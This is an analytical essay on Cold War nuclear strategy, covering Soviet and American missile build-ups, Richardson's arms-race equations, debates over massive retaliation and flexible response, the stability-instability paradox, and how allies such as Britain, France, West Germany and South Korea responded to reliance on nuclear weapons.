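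Russian historians later argued that Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. Craig and Radchenko emphasise a third motive, equality. In April 1961, more than a year before he sent the missiles, Khrushchev compared a possible Soviet base in Cuba with American bases next to the Soviet Union. He wrote in his memoirs that he had wanted to give the Americans "a little of their own medicine".

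These motives are compatible, but there is a problem with each. If a dozen missiles were enough to deter Eisenhower, Khrushchev hardly needed more in Cuba. If he wanted above all to defend Castro, it is odd that he ordered his commander there not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow, and told the Presidium that the future depended "not on Cuba but on our country". He withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The first promise protected Castro, but neither did much to reduce the imbalance in long-range missiles.

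### More missiles and more soldiers

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. Under Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet Union stopped trying to pay for missiles by shrinking the army. It expanded both the missile force and the army, adding many divisions on the Chinese border. Hayes's figures, cited earlier, show the military's share of national output rising over the 1960s. The generals had never accepted that missiles made an army unnecessary. Official doctrine in 1963 still held that a nuclear exchange might not settle a war and that victory would require large ground forces.

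American analysts, who had earlier overestimated the Soviet missile force, now underestimated its growth. In 1963 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) counts 1,254 in 1970, excluding older types, based on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official. Most were in weak silos that were unlikely to survive an attack, so the missiles were useful mainly if the Soviet Union fired first.

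In the late 1960s the vulnerability of Soviet missiles to attack started an argument among military, industrial and political leaders that became known as the "small civil war". One side was willing to keep the vulnerable missiles. The other side, which won, wanted missiles that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed missiles in stronger silos, and each missile carried several warheads aimed at separate targets.

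Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to destroy the American missile force in a first strike. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, but Soviet test records show 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force's ability to destroy American silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence thought it had been a decade earlier. Some analysts had projected as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, whereas the Kataev papers imply a little over 6,000 in 1985. Meanwhile, the United States had begun work on new land-based and submarine missiles, and later on missile defence.

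### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, worked out a simple theory of such rivalries while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two countries, then over time *t*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that do not depend on the rival's forces. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the levels at which neither side changes its forces, as set out in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*:

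*x*₀ = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

*y*₀ = (*lg* + *ah*) / (*ab* − *kl*)

The two countries settle at these levels if *ab* > *kl*, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. If *ab* < *kl*, any departure from these levels grows.

Suppose the countries are identical, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. The equilibrium is then 10 / (1 − *k*):

| *k* = *l* | Where each side settles | Time to close half the remaining distance |
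|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 6.9 |
| 1.1 | Nowhere | Forces grow without limit |

Each country's own motives for arming are the same in every row. Yet when the reactivity of both rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is less than double, they end up with five times the arms, so a large arsenal is weak evidence that a country has large ambitions.

The equations also separate two effects that Khrushchev hoped for in 1959. Suppose both countries are at 100, with *k* = *l* = 0.9, and one disbands half its forces while everything else stays the same. Both eventually return to 100. But if one country's grievance falls permanently from 10 to zero, that country settles at about 47 and its rival at about 53. A unilateral cut lasts only if it changes one of the constants, and Khrushchev did predict that his would weaken the militarists in the West.

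An arms race that would otherwise be stable can become unstable when governments act on old information. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) assumes that both governments' figures are out of date by a time *τ*. In the symmetric example, its condition for stability becomes *τ* < π / (2(1 + *k*)), or about 1.05 when *k* = 0.5 and 0.83 when *k* = 0.9. With longer delays, the two sides overshoot in turn and the lead alternates between them. This looks rather like the American missile build-up of the early 1960s and the Soviet one that followed, but the result depends on governments also being slow to notice their own spending. If only their figures for the rival were late, the race would stay stable whenever *k* was below 1.

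Richardson's model leaves out most of what made the Soviet-American competition unusual. In the model, each country has a single quantity of arms, so neither can replace soldiers with warheads, yet in the later 1950s both sides were cutting troops while racing to build warheads. Governments in the model also know what arms their rival has, whereas in 1959 the United States forecast more than twenty times as many Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 as there turned out to be launchers. The model's constants never change, although Khrushchev's fall plainly changed Soviet policy.

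Richardson tested the equations on the arms race before the First World War, when the two main alliances raised their combined defence budgets from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The fit was excellent, but he had only four data points. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, by the economist Ron Smith (2020), adds that two countries arming for purely domestic reasons could produce the same curve. Smith finds little statistical evidence that such equations are stable. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 seemed to fit better, but that relationship broke down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons.

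### Reaction or domestic politics

Some scholars reject the action-reaction account. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who called it "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought each country's weapons programmes followed their own internal logic.

The troop cuts partly support Senghaas. Khrushchev told his colleagues to go ahead with them no matter how other countries responded, which in Richardson's terms means setting *k* to zero. He wanted workers and money for the civilian economy. His decision to suspend the cuts looks more like a reaction, since he blamed the West's build-up over Berlin. But he had started the Berlin crisis himself, and the suspension also suited officers who had disliked the cuts from the beginning.

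Domestic interests also did much to shape Soviet missile programmes. Clandestine sources told American intelligence in 1961 that the army's field forces were pressing for medium-range missiles of their own. In 1970 rival Soviet design bureaus began developing two ICBMs, the MR UR-100 and the UR-100N, and the Soviet Union eventually deployed both. An American threat might explain why it wanted a new missile, but it does not explain why it wanted two with much the same role.

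Still, the participants in the small civil war were arguing about how to respond to an American threat, because American missiles could destroy the Soviet Union's old silos. Podvig's evidence suggests that the Soviet Union decided to protect its missiles in response to the United States, but that bargaining among the military, industry and party leaders determined which missiles it built and how many. The United States then reacted to an exaggerated estimate of the resulting force.

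For a few years, while both governments were substituting nuclear weapons for troops, the competition in conventional forces eased. By 1960 the American armed forces had shrunk by about a million people since the Korean War, and the Soviet forces by about two million since 1955. Neither side treated the other's smaller army as an opportunity to attack. But the nuclear competition intensified, partly because missiles are easier to hide than divisions. Khrushchev could gain goodwill by announcing the size of his army, but revealing how few ICBMs he had would have removed the threat he was using over Berlin. He kept the number secret, and the United States planned for hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist.

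## Attacks too small for a nuclear reply

The threat of massive retaliation for small attacks became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could drop even a few hydrogen bombs on American cities.

This does not make the threat worthless. Suppose an attacker stands to gain *G*, expects a nuclear war to cost it *N*, and puts the chance of a nuclear reply at *r*. The threat deters the attack if:

*rN* > *G*

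If an attacker would lose a thousand times as much from a nuclear reply as it would gain from the attack, any chance of a reply above one in a thousand is enough to deter it. But the attacker chooses the size of the attack, and a smaller attack makes a nuclear reply less likely as well as reducing the gain. If nobody would start a nuclear war over one village, the chance of a reply is practically zero, and the attacker can take that village now and the next one later.

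### Kaufmann, Kissinger and Taylor

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made an early case against massive retaliation in "The Requirements of Deterrence", which appeared in a 1956 collection alongside his chapter on limited warfare (FEE, *Book Review*, 1956). Kaufmann argued that an attacker has to believe three things: that the defender can carry out the threat, that the resulting damage would outweigh the gains from attacking, and that the defender would really do it. American bombers met the first two conditions. Communist governments would judge the third by what the United States had done before, and it had fought in Korea for three years without using the bomb. If someone tested the threat, a president would have to start a nuclear war or back down, and backing down would weaken the next threat. Kaufmann wanted forces, mostly conventional, that could answer an attack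 at its own level.

Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, argued in his 1956 article *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age* that massive retaliation posed risks out of proportion to American objectives. His book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, a best-seller in 1957, added that governments would become more reluctant to use nuclear weapons as the weapons grew more powerful. His remedy at the time was limited nuclear war, fought with smaller weapons for smaller aims. Keeping such a war limited depends on both sides agreeing where to stop while they are using nuclear weapons on each other. Within a few years, Kissinger came to prefer conventional forces.

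General Maxwell Taylor, who led the Army from 1955 to 1959, made the argument inside the government. In the spring of 1958 he told his colleagues that both superpowers would soon be unwilling to use massive retaliation unless their survival was at stake. He counted any lesser conflict as limited war, even an intense and lengthy fight between American and Soviet troops. The heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps agreed with him. Taylor said the change required a shift of emphasis rather than a vast expansion or more money. After retiring he took the case to the public in *The Uncertain Trumpet*. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* reproduces a passage in which he calls for the United States to be ready to respond "anywhere, any time, with weapons and forces appropriate to the situation". It is hard to see how the country could have done that without more money. The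 Army also stood to gain, since the New Look had threatened it more than any other service, as the historian Brian Linn points out.

### Eisenhower's reply

Eisenhower's government had at first accepted part of this criticism. Its policy paper of March 1956 warned against leaving the country to choose between ignoring local aggression and answering it in a way that risked nuclear devastation. The National Security Council dropped the paragraph containing this warning in May 1957.

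The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) explains why. Eisenhower said that military action could not stay local in Berlin, and probably not in the Near East, and that only wars in underdeveloped areas could really be limited. Wilson, the defence secretary, thought the United States should keep out of small wars altogether and did not want two strategies that each cost billions of dollars. Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, also warned against paying for two separate military capabilities.

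Dulles said that the "little bang weapons" on which the policy relied were about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and he doubted that anyone could fight a limited war with them. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission interrupted to say that weapons with 5 or 10 per cent of the power of the Nagasaki bomb were on the way, though still scarce and expensive. Dulles had not known this. He replied that the allies did not know it either, and that all his assistant secretaries opposed the new policy.

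In 1958 two generals objected to Taylor's plan. Thomas White of the Air Force said it would lead the United States to match the communist countries' conventional forces around the world, which the government had repeatedly judged unaffordable. Nathan Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, feared that the more Americans talked about limited war, the safer Moscow would feel in starting one. Both objections have some force, but neither makes a nuclear reply to a small attack more believable. By 1959 the State Department thought allies increasingly doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons in less serious cases.

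Eisenhower was more flexible than his policy papers. In the summer of 1959 he speculated that three American battalions might fight Soviet troops in Iran without a general war, and decided that an intervention in Cuba would not need nuclear weapons. He said limited hostilities over Berlin would be "only a barroom brawl". According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, his main objection was that the country could not station ground forces all over the world.

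He also said he had seen studies indicating that nuclear weapons did not save manpower. This was a remarkable concession, because saving manpower was much of the reason for the New Look. Radford, Twining's predecessor, had argued earlier in the meeting that nuclear weapons let small units do the work of much larger ones, and that the country would need a completely different force if there was any chance of having to fight without them. He responded to the studies only by going back to the 1953 decision on the New Look. Eisenhower thought the country still had good conventional forces. The new defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told him this was true at ranges up to 2,000 yards, but that they would lack conventional firepower at 15 or 20 miles. Eisenhower asked whether they had thrown away all their artillery, and McElroy indicated that they soon would have.

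A few weeks later the State Department, the Army and the Navy held that conventional forces were inadequate for limited war, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President*. Eisenhower complained to Twining that the services wanted to divert money from what he called the "big deterrent". But in August he approved wording that required planners to expect some conflicts in which nuclear weapons would be unnecessary or inappropriate. He still ruled out a limited war between sizeable American and Soviet forces.

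### What nuclear threats did in the crises of the 1950s

**Indochina, 1954.** France was fighting the communist Viet Minh, and Dulles warned that if China sent its army to help them, the consequences might not be confined to Indochina. China sent weapons and advisers instead. In May the Viet Minh captured the French fortress at Dien Bien Phu. American officers had considered bombing the besiegers, possibly with atomic weapons, but Eisenhower would not act without the support of Congress and allies, and Britain refused. Dulles's warning may have kept the Chinese army out, though China had just lost many soldiers in Korea and the Viet Minh were winning anyway. The warning did not stop the Viet Minh offensive, which was the kind of attack Kaufmann had in mind.

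**The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958.** In September 1954 China began shelling Jinmen, an island just off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. It captured another island in January 1955, and the Nationalists abandoned the Dachen Islands in February. In March Eisenhower and Dulles said publicly that the United States might use atomic weapons in a war there. China offered talks in April, and the shelling stopped soon afterwards. This is the strongest example of a nuclear threat working against a small attack, but most of the evidence is that China's offer came after the threat. China was also courting Asian and African governments at the Bandung conference when it made the offer.

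If the threat did work, it worked only until August 1958, when China resumed heavy shelling. A month earlier, American intelligence had told the Council that fear of general war would probably not stop China from retaliating if the United States used nuclear weapons in the Far East (the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 373d Meeting of the National Security Council*). During the crisis, Dulles asked whether it made sense to rely on such weapons if hostile opinion would prevent the United States from using them. Admiral Burke replied that the crisis was partly a war of nerves.

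Conventional forces broke the blockade of Jinmen. American warships escorted the supply convoys, and Nationalist pilots with American air-to-air missiles shot down Chinese fighters. Mao Zedong ordered his gunners not to fire on the American ships. He evidently feared a wider war, but fear of fighting the American navy would explain the order as well as fear of a nuclear attack would.

When the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian revolution in November 1956, the United States made no nuclear threat. Dulles had already said publicly that the United States did not see the East European countries as potential military allies. Massive retaliation was no use for freeing a country that the Soviet Union was determined to keep. The larger conventional forces that Taylor wanted would hardly have helped either. American troops could reach Hungary only through neutral Austria, Yugoslavia (communist but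 independent of Moscow) or Soviet-controlled territory, and would then have met the Soviet army where it was strongest.

During the Berlin crisis of 1958–61, the Western garrison was too small to defend the city, so NATO relied on the danger that any fight there would spread. In May 1961 Khrushchev told the Presidium that the chance of war was about 5 per cent and that the risk was justified, and he renewed his ultimatum the next month. Fear of a wider war may explain why he never used force against the garrison, but it did not stop East Germany from building the Berlin Wall on its own side of the line, without attacking anyone.

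### The stability–instability paradox

Berlin was dangerous partly because each side doubted that the other could keep a war limited. As both acquired second-strike capability, deliberate all-out war became less likely, and some strategists expected this to make smaller wars more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1965 account of this stability–instability paradox became the standard one. If neither side can gain by striking first with nuclear weapons, each can fight below that level with less fear of provoking a nuclear strike.

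Snyder also saw an opposing effect. A limited war may escalate step by step even when no one would choose an all-out attack, and fear of this may discourage states from starting a limited war. He thought this effect was probably weaker than the first, which still needed heavy qualification. In 1984 Robert Jervis made the paradox conditional, arguing that lower levels of conflict become less stable only to the extent that the nuclear level is stable. Because leaders can never be sure of controlling a war, he thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union without matching its forces at every level. Schram's model, described earlier, includes the same risk of escalation.

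Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, turned the standard version into a formal model. A challenger holds a share *q* of whatever is in dispute. It would win a conventional war with probability *p*, at a cost *c*₁. If it struck first in a nuclear war, it would win with probability *b*₁ and expect to lose *N*₁(1 − *b*₁). The challenger starts a conventional war only if two conditions hold:

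- It gains by fighting: *p* − *c*₁ > *q*.
- It prefers conventional war to a nuclear first strike: *p* − *c*₁ > *b*₁ − *N*₁(1 − *b*₁).

The defender must also prefer conventional war to striking first. Otherwise both sides expect any war to turn nuclear, and neither starts one.

In an invented example, *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.7, *c*₁ = 0.1 and *N*₁ = 5, and the defender has nothing to gain from striking first. Conventional war is then worth 0.6 to the challenger, more than the 0.5 it already has. If its first strike would succeed 95 per cent of the time, striking is worth 0.7, more than conventional war. The defender would expect the strike and launch too, so the challenger stays at peace. If the defender protects its missiles and the success rate falls to 90 per cent, striking is worth 0.4, less than conventional war. The challenger can then count on the war staying conventional, so it attacks.

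The result depends on nuclear war starting only by choice. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that if it can also start by chance, an unstable balance may produce more small wars, because the side with stronger conventional forces may hold back and so encourage its weaker opponent.

They tested this on every pair of nuclear states in each year from 1950 to 1992, a total of 624 pair-years. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. They then counted militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

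| | Pair-years | With a dispute | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable | 306 | 32 | 10% |
| Unstable | 318 | 14 | 4% |

After adjusting for distance, trade, democracy and relative power, they estimated that stability raised the chance of a dispute by 952 per cent. The chance remained small, rising from about 0.05 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent for an average pair. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from almost zero to 0.4 per cent for unstable pairs and from almost zero to 3.4 per cent for stable ones.

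A more serious problem with the comparison is that some of the difference in disputes may simply reflect how much each pair had to fight about. Kroenig and Trager code Israel and South Africa as unable to reach any other nuclear state, and India as able to reach only Pakistan, from 1990. Almost every pair containing one of the three therefore counts as unstable, including pairs such as Israel and South Africa that had little to fight about. The stable group contains the Soviet Union and its main rivals. Kroenig and Trager report that the result survives without the main nuclear rivalries, but their table gives that test the same 624 pair-years as the full sample, which can't be right if they removed those pairs.

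Another statistical study, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were neither significantly more nor less prone to low-level conflict than other pairs. It tested possession rather than second-strike capability, so it does not refute the paradox, but it does make a tenfold effect hard to believe. The evidence is good enough to show that nuclear states keep having small conflicts with each other. It is too weak to show that secure arsenals cause them. (The fighting between India and Pakistan, the case scholars argue about most, falls almost entirely outside the years that Kroenig and Trager studied.)

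Kroenig and Trager recommend keeping the nuclear balance stable and investing in conventional forces for the smaller conflicts that follow. The United States tried much the same combination in the 1960s.

### Flexible response

After taking office in 1961, Kennedy adopted flexible response and brought Taylor back as an adviser. He wanted enough conventional force to meet a limited attack without having to choose between defeat and nuclear war. The renewed Berlin crisis that summer gave him a reason to enlarge the Army quickly.

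In Fort Worth on 22 November 1963, President Kennedy said that in three years his government had increased the defence budget by over 20 per cent. It had added five combat-ready Army divisions, for a total of 16, and five tactical fighter wings. He said he had also doubled the number of nuclear weapons in the strategic alert forces, raised the planned number of Polaris submarines from 24 to 41, and increased tactical nuclear forces in Western Europe by over 60 per cent.

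NATO took longer to adopt flexible response. France opposed it until leaving the alliance's integrated military command in 1966, and the other members adopted it in December 1967. They planned to meet an attack first with direct defence at the level the enemy chose. If that failed, they would escalate deliberately, which could include first use of a few nuclear weapons, with a general nuclear attack as the last resort. European governments did not want to pay for a long conventional war or have one fought on their territory, so the allies left open how long they would hold out before escalating.

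The new divisions did not replace nuclear weapons. The United States still needed nuclear forces to deter a nuclear attack and to back up a conventional defence that might fail, and the Army needed enough troops to make that defence worth trying. The country therefore paid for both, as Humphrey had feared in 1957.

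## How nuclear reliance spread to allies

American allies could copy the New Look to save money on their own armies. They could build nuclear weapons, or get access to American ones, in case the United States failed to defend them. Or they could spend less and let American bombers protect them. Britain did all three to some extent.

### Britain and France look for a cheaper defence

In January 1952 Rab Butler, the British chancellor, warned that defence and exports together demanded more production than the economy could bear. According to Time, Winston Churchill called in the Chiefs of Staff and told them to find a cheaper alternative to piling up guns and tanks. The chiefs secluded themselves at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich for five days that spring and agreed on the Global Strategy Paper.

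*The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee* (Wheeler, 1988) reconstructs the argument from other records because the paper itself was still secret. The secret paper's main author, Sir John Slessor, the head of the Royal Air Force, thought the West could never match Soviet manpower and should compete in science and technology instead. If atomic airpower and adequate ground forces in Europe made war unlikely, Britain could build up its own forces more slowly and stop at a lower level.

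The Chiefs did not expect bombs to reduce the number of troops needed to protect British interests overseas, and they doubted that a threat to bomb the Soviet Union would deter local wars with local causes. Sir Henry Tizard, the government's scientific adviser, similarly feared that Britain might not dare to start an atomic war if the Soviet Union attacked only British shipping.

Britain did not test an atomic bomb until October 1952, so the British Chiefs were proposing to rely on American bombs in place of British troops. The American Chiefs rejected the British view that war had become less likely, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Chiefs of Staff Committee Meeting* (1952). Canada's army chief, Guy Simonds, heard Slessor present the British paper. He noted in University of Toronto Libraries' *Comments on the UK Strategic Concept* (1952) that Britain wanted its own atomic weapons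 at the expense of forces that could not reach the battle in the first few weeks.

Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, went much further in his White Paper of April 1957. British governments had endorsed deterrence for years, but according to Grant's *Home Defence and the Sandys Defence White Paper, 1957*, the claim that it allowed them to cut conventional forces was new. Sandys planned to reduce the armed forces from 690,000 to 625,000 within a year and to 375,000 by the end of 1962. The Chiefs of Staff opposed the cuts bitterly, and the White Paper went through thirteen "final" versions.

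The smaller total let Sandys end conscription. The last call-up was in 1960, and the last conscripts left in May 1963. Sandys set the Army's target at 165,000 and kept limited conscription in reserve in case too few men volunteered, as he confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 26 February 1958 vol 583 cc382-501* (1958).

The government also cut civil defence spending by more than half. Two years earlier, officials had estimated that ten hydrogen bombs would cause twelve million casualties in Britain, and ministers had refused to pay £1,250 million for shelters. Sandys now admitted that nobody could adequately protect the population. Britain was therefore relying on deterrence in place of shelters as well as soldiers, and would have fewer other defences if deterrence failed.

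Sandys explained a second motive to Parliament in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 April 1957 vol 568 cc1758-878* (1957). American bombers based in Britain gave the United States a stake in defending Europe. He asked whether Britain could be sure that every American government would take the same view once the United States had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from home. Richard Crossman, a Labour member, pressed him on whether tactical atomic weapons would make up for the missing troops in Europe. Sandys said it was very difficult to give a clear answer, then insisted that most of Britain's military effort would remain conventional.

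Eisenhower praised the plan for its "courage and nerve", though he admitted that it had disturbed other NATO members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Lauds British Arms Cutback Despite United NATO Opposition*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain's New Defense Policy* warned at the time that Britain would save men rather than money, because new weapons were expensive to develop and build. Hayes's figures, cited earlier, support this. Britain ended conscription, which benefited the economy and the conscripts, but its defence spending hardly fell.

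France tested its first bomb in February 1960. General Pierre Gallois, the best-known advocate of a French nuclear force, argued that a weaker country needs only enough weapons to make the likely losses from conquering it outweigh the gains. In the earlier condition for deterrence, *rN* > *G*, the gain from conquest, *G*, is lower for France alone than for all of Western Europe, so a smaller threatened loss, *N*, is enough. The chance of retaliation, *r*, should also be higher when a country defends itself than when it relies on an ally across an ocean. France could therefore deter the Soviet Union without matching its army or nuclear arsenal.

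This is a good argument for a small force if the force can survive a first strike. French bombers were vulnerable on the ground, and over the next decade France added missiles in silos and on submarines. Gallois's reasoning also applies only to attacks on France. If Soviet troops stopped at the West German border with France, a French president would face the same doubts about retaliating as an American one.

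### The Radford plan and West Germany

On 13 July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Radford wanted to cut the American armed forces by 800,000 people. *Time*'s "The Old Man's Anger" gave the target as 2 million by 1960, down from 2.8 million. The timing was terrible for Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, who had promised NATO twelve divisions and 500,000 men and had just pushed conscription through the lower house of parliament against fierce opposition.

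Four days after the report, the West German ambassador, Heinz Krekeler, asked the State Department for an explanation. He said that the upper house had yet to vote and that the opposition had been calling a force of 500,000 outmoded and unnecessary. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, July 17, 1956* (1956) records that he was told the US government had reached no decision and would discuss any cuts in Europe with NATO first. But Dulles then conceded to reporters that NATO might not need so many German divisions. Adenauer said, "I am lost," and thought the Socialists might have been right all along.

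Adenauer answered in an official bulletin that if East Germany invaded the West, as North Korea had invaded the South, a nuclear reply would almost certainly start an intercontinental missile war. Time quoted him as writing that "we need divisions with conventional weapons" to keep small conflicts local. Kaufmann and Taylor were making a similar case in the United States. In The Spectator's *The Admiral Radford Story* (1956), a German correspondent believed that the first shock was genuine but suspected that by October Adenauer was rather eager to take offence.

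Adenauer soon changed course. Franz Josef Strauss, who became defence minister that autumn, wanted a smaller "quality army" with the most modern weapons. According to *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* (Schwarz, 1989), Strauss had to persuade Adenauer before he could win the argument in NATO, and everyone involved understood that it raised the question of tactical nuclear weapons. In April 1957 Adenauer told a press conference that such weapons were merely a further development of artillery. Eighteen German nuclear scientists protested publicly, and a poll found that 67 per cent of West Germans opposed nuclear weapons for their army.

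Strauss planned to give NATO an army of 195,000 to 200,000 by the end of 1961, organised in small groups on the American "pentomic" model, according to Time's *The Pentomic Army*. The earlier figure of 500,000 covered all the services, not just the army, so the reduction was smaller than it looks. Still, West Germany had cut its planned conventional forces and was asking for nuclear weapons within a year of objecting to the same American policy. American forces had fallen by about 300,000 by 1960, far less than Radford had reportedly wanted.

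### A joint bomb project and shared American weapons

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1957 it began secret talks with France and Italy about making them together. According to *Italy's Nuclear Choices* (Nuti, 2011), France already had a programme that needed money, while Italy mainly wanted to make the United States more willing to share its weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation soon after he took power in France in June 1958.

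The three countries' military cooperation apparently outlasted that decision. The archive's summary of the Wilson Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) describes progress reports under the 1957 agreement and future aims that included jointly owned nuclear weapons. Italian officials may still have hoped to revive the idea, but the memorandum is weak evidence that anyone was still building a joint bomb, since Schwarz describes de Gaulle's break as abrupt.

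The United States offered its allies nuclear sharing. American troops kept custody of the warheads, while allied forces trained to deliver them with their own aircraft, rockets and artillery. In December 1957, NATO agreed in principle to spread these weapons widely in Europe. Sharing gave an ally nuclear firepower without the cost of reactors, enrichment plants or tests, but the American president could still refuse to release the warheads.

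Italy hosted American nuclear weapons for status as well as firepower. The Italian diplomat Massimo Magistrati predicted in 1953 that only countries with access to nuclear weapons would make NATO's crucial decisions. In 1955 Italy accepted an American unit that later received nuclear rockets, and it then agreed to host 30 Jupiter missiles. It bargained hard over both, and the United States paid much of the cost of the Jupiters. Nuti concludes that Italy never gained the equality it wanted with Britain and France.

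Nuclear sharing did not remove American worries about West Germany. A 1963 Atomic Energy Commission report, summarised by the Wilson Center (1963), considered what would happen if West Germany helped to pay for France's uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. The commission feared a French–German alliance that could dominate Western Europe. That year the United States was also proposing a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, but the plan collapsed. West Germany settled for a seat on NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, and in 1969 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

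### South Korea after the American withdrawal

South Korea had more reason than West Germany to fear abandonment, because the United States actually withdrew a division. In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to provide most of the troops for their own defence. By the spring of 1971 about 20,000 American soldiers had left South Korea, although its president, Park Chung Hee, objected. Park began a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

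The United States found out and threatened to withhold financing for a nuclear power station and to reconsider the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Park had been building up his conventional forces throughout, so the bomb was meant to supplement his army rather than replace part of it. A government that fears losing its protector has reason to pursue both, because it would have to replace the protector's troops as well as its nuclear threat.

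### Treaties, troops or threats

Scholars disagree about why most allies never built a bomb. Dan Reiter emphasises outside security commitments, which can include treaties, foreign troops and nuclear weapons on the ally's soil. Alexander Lanoszka puts more weight on troops, which an ally can see and would be in the way of an attack. Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States stopped West Germany from building a bomb by threatening to abandon it, and that such threats work when an ally depends on its protector and has no other source of protection.

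Statistical studies have not settled whether protection by a nuclear ally discourages states from seeking their own bomb. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) reviews studies with conflicting results. Some found that allies of nuclear states were less likely to acquire a bomb but no less likely to try. Others found that allies were more likely to start a programme or acquire a bomb, and another found that a nuclear guarantee discouraged every stage from early exploration to acquisition. The studies cover different countries and years, and few states have tried to build a bomb.

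Narang suggests that the terms and institutions of an alliance affect how much allies arm themselves. Some treaties specify when the protector must act, link defence to other issues or set up permanent military bodies. These provisions take effort to negotiate, so they may show how serious the protector is. Narang found that between 1950 and 2001, allies with more precise and institutionalised commitments spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. However, protectors may write detailed treaties mainly with allies they already value highly, in which case the treaty would reflect a strong commitment rather than cause the allies' restraint.

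His opening historical contrast is also doubtful. He treats Britain and France as failures of the American guarantee, but Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947, two years before NATO existed. He counts South Korea and Taiwan as successes, although both had secret nuclear weapons programmes that the United States had to stop.

The history of South Korea's nuclear programme supports Lanoszka's argument about how it began and Gerzhoy's about how it ended. US troop withdrawals helped to start the programme, and the threat to withdraw more support helped to end it. The threat worked because the United States still had troops and money to withhold, and a protector loses that influence once it has left.

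Sweden is hard to fit into any of these explanations, because it had no alliance with a nuclear state. It was close to the Soviet Union and had good engineers, its own uranium and a substantial nuclear programme. In the 1950s its military leaders asked for tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, and planners considered a force of about 100.

Sweden's armed forces then began to lose interest. The bomb would have to be funded from a limited defence budget, and officers feared it would take money they needed for aircraft, ships and army brigades. The American services had not faced this choice because the Atomic Energy Commission paid for their warheads. Sweden also had strong domestic opposition to the bomb, and its leaders privately expected Western help in a war. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The budget conflict explains only part of the decision, but it shows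 why a country starting a nuclear programme from nothing may find that the weapons compete for money with the conventional forces they were supposed to make cheaper.

### Letting the United States pay

An ally that trusts American protection can spend less on defense even if it has no nuclear weapons. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained this in 1966 by treating deterrence as a public good, something that benefits everyone in a group whether or not they pay for it. If American bombers deter a Soviet attack on NATO, protecting Belgium does not leave Norway less protected. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to spend.

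A simple version of the argument gives ally *i* an income *I*<sub>*i*</sub>. It would spend a share *β* of this on defence if it were alone. If its allies together spend *Q*, and it values private consumption and total alliance defence logarithmically, it does best by spending:

*q*<sub>*i*</sub> = *βI*<sub>*i*</sub> − (1 − *β*)*Q*

If the result is negative, the country spends nothing. The table uses invented incomes and sets *β* at 0.1, so each country would spend 10 per cent by itself.

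| | Income | Defence spending in the alliance | Share of income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large ally | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Small ally | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| | | | |
| Slightly larger ally | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |
| Slightly smaller ally | 950 | 26 | 2.8% |

In the second pair, a 5 per cent difference in income leaves one country with almost three times the burden of the other. Together they buy 103 units of defence, hardly more than the 100 the larger would have bought alone. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, as expected, NATO's larger economies tended to spend a greater share of their income on defence.

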